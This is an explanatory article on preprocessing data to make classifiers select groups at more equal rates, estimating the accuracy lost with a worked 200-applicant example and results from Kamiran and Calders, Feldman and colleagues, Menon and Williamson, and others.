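# Preprocessing training data for fairer classifiers: reducing disparate impact and what it costs in accuracy

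## Disparate impact, accuracy and the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. In the simplest setting there are two classes, such as "interview" and "reject", and one of them is the outcome people want. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from training data, a table of past cases with one row per person. Each row contains the person's features, such as education or working hours, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. The trained classifier then predicts labels for new people.

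If past decisions favoured one group, the labels reflect that preference, and a classifier that learns them well will repeat it. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an employment bureau that wants to match candidates to jobs automatically. Its records show whom companies hired, and the companies systematically favoured white men for senior board positions. A model trained on those records will also favour white men for those positions.

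Preprocessing is one way to reduce disparate impact. It changes the data before the classifier is trained on it, so that the classifier selects the groups at more equal rates. This usually lowers accuracy, and much of the research is about by how much.

The protected attribute, which many papers call the "sensitive attribute", is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. Most of the work deals with two groups and two labels. The advantaged group is the one selected more often in the original data, and the other is the disadvantaged group.

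### An example with 200 applicants

A hypothetical employer has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The only feature is whether the applicant has a degree. The label is a recruiter's verdict of suitable or not suitable.

| Group | Degree | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A | No | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| B | Yes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
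| B | No | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Both | | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Of the 90 people with a degree, 72 are suitable, compared with 28 of the 110 without one. The obvious rule is therefore to select everyone with a degree. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. This rule correctly selects 72 people and correctly rejects 82, so its accuracy is 154 out of 200, or 77%.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier gives the favourable outcome. Here it is 60% for group A and 30% for group B. There are two common ways to compare the rates:

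- The disparate impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's. Here it is 0.5, and equal rates would give 1.
- The parity gap subtracts the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's. Here it is 30 percentage points. Papers also call it discrimination or statistical parity difference.

Kamiran and Calders use the gap, partly because it is the numerator of the standard test for whether two hiring rates differ. They grant that a ratio is just as defensible. The choice matters most when a classifier selects few people. Rates of 6% and 3% also give a ratio of 0.5, but the gap is only 3 points.

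The labels are unequal too. The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose recorded label is favourable, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The degree rule therefore turns a 20-point gap in the labels into a 30-point gap in the predictions. Even a perfect classifier, one that reproduced every label, would have a ratio of only 0.67. Anyone who wants a higher ratio than that has to accept some predictions that contradict the labels, and this is where the loss of accuracy comes from. (Whether contradicting a label is really a mistake depends on whether the recruiter's verdicts were fair in the first place.)

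Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If 90 of 100 applicants are unsuitable, a classifier that rejects everybody is 90% accurate. The balanced error rate avoids this problem by averaging the error rates of the two classes. Rejecting everybody then scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. In the 200-applicant example, the degree rule misses 28 of the 100 suitable applicants and wrongly selects 18 of the 100 unsuitable ones, so its balanced error rate is 23%. Its ordinary error rate is also 23%, but only because the two classes are the same size.

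Other fairness measures are based on errors instead of selection rates. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people the classifier selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it selects. Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. The degree rule satisfies neither, because it selects 80% of the suitable people in group A but 60% in group B, and 30% of the unsuitable people in group A but 10% in group B.

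A perfect classifier would satisfy equalised odds and still select the groups at 60% and 40%. Equalised odds and equal selection rates are therefore different goals, and a method that does well on one may do badly on the other. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) concludes that many fairness measures are difficult or impossible to combine, and that there is no clear guideline on which is best.

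### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

Disparate impact was a legal idea before it was a statistic, and it goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where every job paid less than any job in the other departments. When the company dropped that policy, it required workers to have a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor, and it later accepted passes in two aptitude tests instead. New employees needed both the diploma and the test passes to work outside Labor.

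The requirements applied to everyone but did not affect everyone equally. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The disparate impact ratio for these figures is about 0.35, although the Court did not calculate one and set no numerical limit. It asked whether the requirements were related to the work. They did not seem to be, since white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs satisfactorily without diplomas. The Court held that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

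Many papers on classifiers aim for a ratio of 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule in US guidelines on hiring and other employment decisions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, issued the guidelines jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under the text in federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

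The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb under the guidelines. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants. An employer can also defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, which means producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Where two procedures are about equally valid, employers are expected under the guidelines to use the one with less adverse impact. If preprocessing produces a classifier that has a higher ratio of selection rates and predicts almost as well, it is therefore hard to justify keeping the old one.

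Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, brought the rule into computer science as a formal definition. They acknowledged that it was a simplification, since the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" and their definition ignores statistical significance. Significance matters a good deal in small samples. Kamiran and Calders illustrate their own measure with ten job applicants, of whom four out of five men and two out of five women are accepted. The ratio is 0.5, but one more accepted woman would raise it to 0.75. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. In the 200-applicant example, chance is an implausible explanation for the 30-point gap,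 which is about four and a half standard errors from zero.

The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, but researchers can use the 0.8 threshold as a benchmark regardless of the guidelines' legal force.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The first idea most people have is to delete the column. If the learning algorithm never sees sex or race, how could it discriminate?

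In the 200-applicant example, the degree rule does not use group membership, yet it selects group A at twice the rate of group B. An algorithm looking for the most accurate rule would choose the degree rule even if the group column were included, because in both groups most people with a degree are suitable and most people without one are not.

Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on real data, once with the protected attribute and once without it. A decision tree is a classifier that predicts by applying a sequence of tests to the features. Each figure below is the parity gap in the tree's predictions.

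| Dataset | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |

Census Income has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Deleting sex did not reduce the gap there, which rose slightly but by too little to be meaningful. On the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, deleting sex cut the gap roughly in half but still left almost 18 points. The method gives no way to know beforehand which of these two results to expect.

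When a sensitive feature is deleted from the training data, other features stand in for it. Caton and Haas list occupation, education, income and working hours among the known proxies for gender, and postcode among those for race. The Census Income dataset contains several of these, as well as a family relationship feature with values such as "husband" and "wife", so deleting the sex column removes very little information about sex. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the colour-coded maps that marked the districts where American banks would not invest.

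One could also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders tried this, removing sex and then the features most correlated with it, one at a time. The parity gap shrank, but accuracy also fell, because a feature that helps predict someone's sex often helps predict their income too. On Census Income, almost all of their preprocessing methods gave a better combination of accuracy and parity gap than deletion did.

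Feldman and colleagues test for proxies by removing the protected attribute and training a classifier to predict it from the remaining features. If even the best such classifier predicts poorly, no classifier that uses those features can treat the groups very differently. They measure the predictions by balanced error rate, because a classifier could get high plain accuracy by always predicting the larger group.

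In the 200-applicant example the guesser says "A" for anyone with a degree and "B" for anyone without. It is wrong about 40% of group A and 30% of group B, so its balanced error rate is 35%. The link with the parity gap is simple. If selecting people and guessing that they belong to group A are the same act, then

balanced error rate = (1 − parity gap) / 2,

and a gap of 0.30 gives 0.35. Feldman and colleagues use this to work out how good a guesser has to be before the four-fifths rule is in danger. Write β for the disadvantaged group's selection rate. At a ratio of exactly 0.8 the advantaged group's rate is β/0.8, the gap is β/4, and the balanced error rate is 1/2 − β/8. With β at 0.30 the threshold is 46.25%. The guesser's 35% is well below that, so the degree column alone carries enough information about group membership to break the rule.

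The test gets weaker as β falls. When a classifier selects very few people from the disadvantaged group, the threshold approaches 50%, which is what random guessing achieves. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring very few of them.

### Data, training or predictions

If deletion is not enough, another part of the process has to change, and Caton and Haas group the methods by which part they change.

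Preprocessing changes the data. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a fairness measure to the quantity the learning algorithm optimises. Post-processing adjusts the predictions after training, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group.

The main argument for changing the training data is that any learning algorithm can then be trained on it. Kamiran and Calders compared their methods with two alternatives that build fairness into the learner, one for decision trees and one for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The decision-tree method performed about as well as theirs, but it only produces decision trees, so it will do badly on datasets that decision trees don't suit. Someone who has changed the data can switch to a different learner. Feldman and colleagues make the same argument for their approach, and suggest that this flexibility explains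 why they reached higher accuracy than rival methods at the same level of fairness.

Post-processing is also flexible, and in one respect more so, since it needs only the predictions and each person's group. An organisation that has bought a finished model may have no other option. However, applying separate thresholds requires the protected attribute at the time of decision. Kamiran and Calders object that it is contradictory to use someone's sex to ensure that the decision does not depend on it, and they warn that this may count as reverse discrimination when someone is legally accountable for the result. Preprocessing needs the attribute only during training, so the resulting classifier can be group-blind, meaning that it does not take the protected attribute as an input when it makes a prediction.

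As Caton and Haas note, preprocessing has no direct influence on what the learning algorithm optimises, so balanced training data make balanced predictions likely but do not guarantee them. For that reason, Kamiran and Calders changed only the training records in their experiments and measured both accuracy and the parity gap on separate, unaltered records.

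## Estimating the loss of accuracy before changing the data

Before changing any records, an organisation can estimate how much accuracy it would lose. A rough estimate requires only the sizes of the two groups, the gap between their selection rates and the accuracy of the current classifier. A better estimate also requires the classifier's scores, which are its estimates of each person's chance of being suitable.

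Bringing the selection rates together should reduce accuracy. An accurate classifier selects the people who are more likely than not to be suitable and rejects everyone else, so changing the selection rates means reversing some decisions that were right more often than wrong. For example, rejecting someone who has an 80% chance of being suitable lowers the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 20%, which is a loss of 0.6 correct decisions on average. For someone with a 50% chance, reversing the decision makes no difference to expected accuracy. In general, if η is the person's chance of being suitable, reversing the better decision reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2η − 1|.

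### Starting from a perfect classifier

Kamiran and Calders began with a classifier that reproduces every label. The difference between the two groups' selection rates is then the same as the difference between their rates of positive labels in the data. Reducing it means deliberately selecting unsuitable people from the disadvantaged group or rejecting suitable people from the advantaged group.

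In a group of m people, one selection more or less changes the selection rate by 1/m. A single mistake therefore moves the rate further in a small group than in a large one, and the cheapest plan is to make all the mistakes in the smaller group. Cutting the gap by g takes g × m mistakes. Dividing by the total number of people gives

loss of accuracy = smaller group's share × cut in the parity gap.

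This plan changes how many people the classifier selects, which may be impossible for a bank with a limited number of loans or a university with a limited number of places. Such an organisation has to reject one more member of the advantaged group for every extra member of the disadvantaged group it selects. With groups of m and k people, each swap costs two mistakes and cuts the gap by 1/m + 1/k, so

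loss of accuracy = 2 × one group's share × the other group's share × cut in the parity gap.

The Census Income data contain 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points higher among the men. Women make up 33.15% of the records, so closing the gap completely would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by 0.3315 × 19.45 = 6.4 points. The classifier would have to label about 3,150 women as high earners when they are not. If it has to select the same number of people as before, its accuracy falls by 2 × 0.3315 × 0.6685 × 19.45 = 8.6 points, because it makes about 2,100 wrong decisions in each group.

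The loss of accuracy is greatest when the two groups are the same size, because both formulas then give a loss of half a point for each point of the gap. When the disadvantaged group is small, the loss looks minor. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, closing a 20-point gap lowers overall accuracy by only one point, but all of the mistakes fall within that group, so one in five of its members gets a wrong decision.

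### Imperfect classifiers and scores

A real classifier makes mistakes, so some reversals will correct them. If a classifier is 77% accurate, reversing a randomly chosen decision makes a correct decision wrong 77% of the time and a wrong one correct 23% of the time, for an average net loss of 0.54 correct decisions per reversal. Kamiran and Calders prove that the expected loss from random reversals is the loss from the formulas above multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1).

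Their decision tree for Census Income had an accuracy of 86.05% and a parity gap of 16.48 points. The multiplier is 0.721, so closing the gap at random would lower accuracy by about 3.9 points, or 5.3 with the number of selections held constant. The multiplier rises with accuracy, so closing the same gap would lower a better classifier's accuracy by more, and would not lower the accuracy of one that is right half the time.

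In the 200-applicant example, the formula gives 0.54 × 0.5 × 30 = 8.1 points. Counting people gives the same answer. To raise group B's selection rate from 30% to 60%, the employer can select 30 of the 70 group B applicants without degrees, chosen by lot. Of the 70, 16 are suitable, so these 30 include on average 6.9 suitable people and 23.1 unsuitable ones. The net loss is 16.3 correct decisions out of 200, and accuracy falls from 77% to 68.9%. Rejecting 30 people with degrees from group A instead would lower accuracy by 9 points, because 80% of them are suitable.

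The formula and the count agree so closely only because the degree rule's rejections in group B happen to be correct 77% of the time, the same as its decisions overall. When a classifier is much more reliable for one group than the other, the formula can be quite inaccurate.

A ratio of 0.8 reduces accuracy less than equal rates do. The employer can leave group A at 60% and raise group B to 48%, which takes 18 extra selections and lowers accuracy by 4.9 points. Both plans increase the number of people selected, from 90 to 120 for equal rates and to 108 for a ratio of 0.8. An employer who can interview only 90 people has to take 45 from each group to equalise the rates, which lowers accuracy by 8.6 points.

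Choosing by lot loses more accuracy than necessary if the employer knows more about the applicants. Suppose that an interview score divided the 70 group B applicants without degrees into 20 borderline cases, of whom 9 are suitable, and 50 weak ones, of whom 7 are suitable. Selecting all 20 borderline applicants would lose only 2 correct decisions, since they are almost as likely to be suitable as not. Selecting another 10 from the weak group would lose 7.2 more. Equalizing the selection rates would then reduce accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 8.1, and closing the first 20 points of the gap would account for only one of those 4.6 points. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 would require selecting only 18 of the borderline applicants and would reduce accuracy by less than a point.

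Kamiran and Calders found the same pattern on Census Income with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes. Setting a separate cut-off on the scores for each group did considerably better than random reversals. Random reversals lose accuracy at a constant rate, whereas moving a cut-off first affects the people whose classification is least certain, so early reductions in the gap lose less accuracy than later ones. This is also why a real method can beat the random estimate. One of their resampling methods cut the decision tree's gap by 13.16 points and lost 1.75 points of accuracy, where the formula with the lower estimate predicts a loss of 3.1.

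### A floor on the error

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier selects both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates. This result holds for any classifier, while the estimates so far start from a particular one.

The proof is short. Let a and b be the base rates of the two groups, and let s be the selection rate they share. If s is lower than a, the classifier must have rejected suitable people amounting to at least a − s of group A. If s is higher than a, it must have selected unsuitable people amounting to at least s − a. Either way, group A's error rate is at least |a − s|. By the same reasoning, group B's is at least |b − s|. Adding the two gives

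error in A + error in B ≥ |a − s| + |s − b| ≥ |a − b|.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. If the classifier leaves a parity gap of d, the same argument shows that the two groups' error rates add up to at least |a − b| − d.

The proof doesn't depend on the features or the learning algorithm, so no transformation of the data can avoid the lower bound. No higher bound holds in general. Zhao and Gordon give the extreme case in which everyone in one group is suitable and nobody in the other is. A classifier that selects everybody then has error rates of 0% and 100% for the two groups, which add up to exactly the base-rate gap.

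The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. With that weighting, overall error is at least the smaller group's share times the base-rate gap. This minimum equals Kamiran and Calders's loss for a perfect classifier. On Census Income, no classifier with equal selection rates can be more than 93.6% accurate, whatever features it uses.

However, this is a lower bound on the error and does not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose. In the 200-applicant example, the base rates differ by 20 points, so under equal selection rates the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. The degree rule, which is not designed to equalize selection rates, already has error rates of 24% and 22%, for a total of 46%. The employer therefore cannot tell from the bound alone whether equalizing selection rates would reduce accuracy by ten points or not at all.

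Equalising selection rates can leave accuracy unchanged even when the floor is well above zero. Suppose the base rates are 70% and 55% and the features don't help predict who is suitable. The most accurate rule is to select everyone, which already gives equal rates. Accuracy can also fall when the floor is zero. Suppose two equally large groups both have a base rate of 40%, and the features identify the suitable people perfectly in one group but don't help at all in the other. The most accurate classifier selects 40% of the first group and nobody from the second, and equalising the rates lowers overall accuracy by at least 4 percentage points.

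### When the classifier cannot see the group

The 8.1-point estimate assumed that the employer could select some group B applicants without degrees while rejecting everyone in group A without one. A group-blind classifier cannot do this, because its only input in the example is whether the applicant has a degree. It can only select the same fraction p of applicants with degrees, and the same fraction q of those without, in each group.

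Group A's selection rate is then 0.6p + 0.4q and group B's is 0.3p + 0.7q, so the gap is 0.3 × (p − q). The gap closes only when p equals q, which means the classifier ignores the degree. Its accuracy is then 50% for every value of p, because exactly half of the applicants are suitable.

For a ratio of 0.8, q must be at least 9/19 of p. The most accurate choice is to select everyone with a degree and, at random, about 47% of those without one.

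| Rule | Group A selected | Group B selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree rule | 60% | 30% | 77% |
| Ratio 0.8, using group | 60% | 48% | 72.1% |
| Equal rates, using group | 60% | 60% | 68.9% |
| Ratio 0.8, group-blind | 79% | 63% | 64.2% |
| Equal rates, group-blind | any rate | same rate | 50% |

The group-blind rule with a ratio of 0.8 selects 142 people. If the employer has to keep to 90, accuracy falls to 59%.

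Reducing the gap by one point lowers the group-blind classifier's accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 0.27 points when the classifier can use the group. This difference matters because people often choose preprocessing to get a group-blind classifier. The optimal classifiers in Kamiran and Calders's theorems rely heavily on the protected attribute, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what methods that do not use it at prediction time can achieve.

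The example is more extreme than most real data. Its only useful feature is also the only one that indicates group membership, so a group-blind classifier has no other information to use.

### The most accurate thresholds

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, explain when group-blindness causes a large loss of accuracy. They found that the most accurate classifier at a given level of fairness still compares each person's chance of being suitable with a threshold, but the threshold can differ from person to person.

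Suppose the employer is willing to give up λ points of accuracy for each point off the parity gap. Selecting a person whose chance of being suitable is η adds 2η − 1 correct decisions on average. It also changes the gap. If the person belongs to group A, whose share of all applicants is π_A, the gap widens in proportion to 1/π_A. If they belong to group B, it narrows in proportion to 1/π_B. The employer should select the person only if the gain in accuracy is greater than λ times the widening of the gap. When the classifier knows the group, this gives

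- threshold for group A = 1/2 + λ / (2π_A)
- threshold for group B = 1/2 − λ / (2π_B)

In the 200-applicant example, both shares are one half, so the thresholds are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ. Small values of λ don't change who is selected. At λ = 0.271, group B's threshold falls to 22.9%, the chance that a group B applicant without a degree is suitable, so the employer can start selecting from those 70 people. Group A's threshold rises to 77.1%, still below the 80% chance that a group A applicant with a degree is suitable, so those applicants keep their places. Each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by 0.271 points, so removing 30 points lowers it by 8.1.

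A group-blind classifier has to work with the probability that someone with these features belongs to each group. Its threshold is

1/2 + (λ/2) × [P(A | features) / π_A − P(B | features) / π_B].

The threshold is higher for people whose features are typical of group A and lower for those whose features are typical of group B. In the example, two thirds of the people with degrees belong to group A. As λ rises, the threshold for people with degrees climbs from 50% towards 80%, and the threshold for people without degrees falls towards 25%. At λ = 0.9, each threshold reaches the actual chance that the people it applies to are suitable. Above that value, the degree is no longer worth using.

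If a feature predicted suitability but was unrelated to group, the bracket would be zero, the threshold would stay at 1/2, and the classifier could use the feature without widening the gap. Menon and Williamson therefore relate the trade-off to the "alignment" between the two sets of probabilities. The loss is large when the features that indicate suitability also indicate group membership, and small otherwise.

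This suggests a way to forecast the loss. The organisation trains one model to estimate each person's chance of being suitable and another to estimate their chance of belonging to each group. It then applies the threshold formula to records that neither model has seen, increases λ until the selection rates reach the target, and notes the accuracy at that point. The second model is unnecessary if the classifier will be allowed to use group membership. The forecast depends on how accurate the models are, and it gives the accuracy of the best available rule, which a classifier trained on altered data may not match.

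The target can also be a ratio. In the preprint *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), Menon and Williamson treat the classifier's decisions as guesses of group membership, as Feldman and colleagues had done, but weight the errors by group. For a ratio of 0.8, wrong guesses about members of group A get a weight of 4/9 and those about members of group B get 5/9. The ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when the weighted error is at least 4/9, or 44.4%. The degree rule's weighted error is 34.4%, so its ratio is below 0.8. This threshold is the same for every classifier, whereas Feldman and colleagues' threshold shifted with the disadvantaged group's selection rate.

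Menon and Williamson did not work out explicitly how far the thresholds have to move to meet a given limit, as *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) notes in its account of earlier work. Others have since filled this in:

- *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the shift for selection rates. As in the formulas above, it is inversely proportional to the group's share.
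- *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) covers limits that allow some gap to remain. It also covers cases where one type of mistake is worse than the other, in which the starting point is no longer 1/2.
- *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the approach to several protected attributes.

### The cost of equalised odds

Requiring equal selection rates reduces accuracy more as the classifier improves. In the 200-applicant example, it would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by 10 points, compared with 8.1 for the degree rule. A perfect classifier already satisfies equalised odds, so requiring that criterion would not reduce its accuracy.

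Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, draw a similar distinction from the experimental literature. They conclude that criteria based on selection rates tend to reduce accuracy, while criteria based on error rates often reduce it little or not at all. The loss under error-rate criteria depends on how well the features predict the label.

The degree rule is far from perfect, and requiring equalised odds lowers its accuracy. If the rule can use group membership, the most accurate solution is to select five sixths of the group A applicants with degrees, all group B applicants with degrees, and one sixth of the group B applicants without. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 66.7% and a false positive rate of 25%. Accuracy falls by 6.2 points, to 70.8%. The selection rates are 50% and 41.7%, so this rule also passes the four-fifths test, although the employer could reach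 a ratio of 0.8 with a smaller loss of accuracy by targeting it directly.

Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, lowers accuracy by at least 4.5 points. The employer loses the least accuracy by rejecting 15 of the group A applicants with degrees. This is unattractive because it lowers group A's true positive rate from 80% to 60% without helping anyone in group B. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues show that the most accurate classifier under equal opportunity is again an ordinary one with a different threshold for each group. A group-blind rule does as badly here as it did on selection rates. Its only feature is the degree, so it can equalise the true positive rates only by ignoring the degree, and its accuracy drops to 50%.

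In some cases, equal opportunity removes all the accuracy a classifier could gain from its features, even if it uses group membership. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, construct data for which no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than one that makes the same decision for everyone. In one of their examples, three eighths of the population belong to the first group and have a feature that gives them a 45% chance of being suitable. Everyone else has a chance of at least 75%. The most accurate classifier rejects only the people at 45% and is right 68.75% of the time. To satisfy equal opportunity, it would also have to reject many people from the second group who are very likely to be suitable, which would lose more accuracy than rejecting the people at 45% gains. The most accurate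 classifier that satisfies equal opportunity therefore selects everyone and is right 65% of the time. This cannot happen when the features completely determine the label, because a perfect classifier is then possible.

Asking for equalised odds and equal selection rates together is much more expensive than asking for either alone. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a lower bound on the error of any classifier that satisfies equalised odds. Let p be the share of all people whose label is favourable. Then

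error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − parity gap / base-rate gap).

Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates that the groups share. A group with base rate r has a selection rate of FPR + r × (TPR − FPR), so the parity gap between two groups is their base-rate gap multiplied by the absolute value of TPR − FPR. A small parity gap therefore requires TPR and FPR to be close, which means the classifier can hardly tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. The overall error is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR, which is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − TPR + FPR), and the bound follows.

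When the parity gap is zero, the bound equals min(p, 1 − p), the error rate of a classifier that gives everyone the more common label. The bound is exact in the 200-applicant example because half of the applicants are suitable. The equalised-odds rule has a parity gap of 8.3 points and an error rate of 29.2%. Closing the rest of the gap while keeping the error rates equal would lower accuracy by 2.5 points for each point of gap removed, to 50%. On Census Income, where about 24% of people have the favourable label, a classifier with equal error rates that matched the decision tree's accuracy of 86.05% would have a parity gap of at least 8 points.

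Smola and Smola also looked at which group's predictions get worse under equalised odds. They used Census Income, Californian income data, and COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended. They split each dataset at random in ten ways and measured how well a decision separated the two classes by TPR − FPR. In all 30 cases, the best decision with equal error rates did as well on the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold rule for that group alone, so the whole loss fell on the easier-to-predict group. In the 200-applicant example, both groups lose, because the degree rule separates the classes equally well in both but makes a different mix of errors in each. Both groups have to move to a common pair of error rates, which lowers TPR − FPR from 50 to 41.7 points in each.

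## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

Every estimate so far has counted a prediction as a mistake when it differs from the recorded label. If the label is wrong, the prediction may be right, so part of the measured loss of accuracy may come from counting correct predictions as mistakes.

In the 200-applicant example, the recruiter judged 54 group B applicants without degrees to be unsuitable. Suppose 20 of those verdicts were wrong. The earlier plan of selecting 30 group B applicants without degrees by lot still lowers accuracy on the recorded labels from 77% to 68.9%. But if accuracy is measured on the true labels, the same selections raise it slightly, from 67.0% to 67.4%. The degree rule is only 67.0% accurate on the true labels because it rejects the 20 people the recruiter misjudged. The plan improves on it because the 30 extra selections include, on average, 15.4 suitable people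 and 14.6 unsuitable ones.

### Three explanations for a gap in the labels

One group may have a lower base rate because the labels are biased. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give the example of a US health care algorithm that used the predicted cost of treating patients as a stand-in for their need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average at the same risk score. Labels can also be biased without any prejudice. Kamiran and Calders imagine researchers each surveying hospitals in a different region, with one quicker than the others to call a patient anxious. A classifier trained on the combined survey would learn that people in that region are unusually anxious.

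Outcomes may also be missing. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, which researchers call the selective labels problem. This matters here because equalising selection rates usually means accepting the kind of people the organisation used to reject, whose outcomes it never saw. If the employer had verdicts only for the 90 applicants with degrees, selecting 30 more people from group B could change accuracy by up to 15 points in either direction. Labelling every rejected applicant "unsuitable" would hide the problem by replacing missing outcomes with false labels.

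Some people may also be missing from the data entirely. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit, and falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues think it plausible that people were more willing to report foreign nationals than Dutch nationals for the same offence, in which case the data would include too few Dutch offenders.

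Finally, the labels may be correct and the groups may really differ. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank whose customers are more likely to keep up their mortgage payments after losing a job if their families can help. The bank cannot observe family support, but it may correlate with ethnicity, so using ethnicity would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would be illegal. Similarly, male drivers have more accidents, but since December 2012 insurers in the EU have not been allowed to charge women less. In these cases, the law requires fairness even though it lowers accuracy.

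All three explanations can fit the same records. The recruiter's 200 verdicts may all be correct, or 20 may be wrong. Or the files may lack 50 suitable group B applicants, 30 with degrees and 20 without, perhaps because the firm discouraged them from applying. The table compares the degree rule with a rule that also selects 30 group B applicants without degrees. The last row also counts the missing applicants.

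| Explanation | Degree rule | Equal rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct | 77.0% | 68.9% | −8.1 |
| 20 people misjudged | 67.0% | 67.4% | +0.4 |
| 50 people missing | 73.6% | 71.2% | −2.4 |

In the last two rows, the true base rate is 60% in both groups, yet equalising the selection rates raises accuracy in one row and lowers it in the other. Equal base rates therefore don't guarantee that selection rates can be equalised without losing accuracy. Accuracy rises only if the extra people selected are more likely than not to be suitable. Among group B applicants without degrees, 51% are actually suitable if the recruiter misjudged 20 of them, 40% if 50 applicants are missing, and 23% if the labels are correct.

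Applicants missing from the records also distort the parity gap. The degree rule selects 30% of the group B applicants on file but 40% of all 150, so a third of the 30-point gap comes from missing records. Wrong labels don't affect the parity gap, because selection rates can be calculated without labels, but they do distort the true positive rate. If the recruiter misjudged 20 people, the degree rule selects 24 of group B's 60 suitable applicants, which is a true positive rate of 40% rather than the 60% calculated from the records.

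### When a fairness constraint corrects the bias

If the labels are biased, a fairness constraint might still lead the learner to the classifier it would have found with correct labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each group has its own best classifier. Both classifiers select the same share of their group and make random errors at the same rate η, so the true base rates are equal. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population. Some of its members drop out of the data, and each suitable member who remains is labeled "unsuitable" with probability ν.

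An ordinary learner can tolerate some of this. It fails when most of the people it should select from the disadvantaged group are labelled "unsuitable", because rejecting the whole group then matches the recorded labels best. With an error rate of 20% and nobody missing from the data, this happens once ν exceeds 37.5%.

Requiring equal opportunity on the biased records can prevent it. The wrong labels fall on suitable people at random, so they don't change the true positive rate among those who keep the right label, and the best classifier still satisfies the constraint. A classifier that rejected the whole disadvantaged group would have to reject the whole advantaged group as well, which is too costly if the advantaged group is large and its labels are reasonably predictable. If wrong labels are the only bias, the learner finds the best classifier when

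2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

With two equally large groups and an error rate η of 20%, this holds until ν reaches 75%, so the constraint improves true accuracy when the recruiter mislabels between 37.5% and 75% of the suitable people in the disadvantaged group. Below that range, the ordinary learner finds the same classifier without the constraint. Blum and Stangl also proved that when the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, equal opportunity works however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled members of the group remain.

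Equalised odds does not correct for wrong labels. When suitable people in the disadvantaged group are labelled "unsuitable", the best classifier still selects them, but each selection counts as a false positive. The classifier therefore appears to have a higher false positive rate in that group and fails the test.

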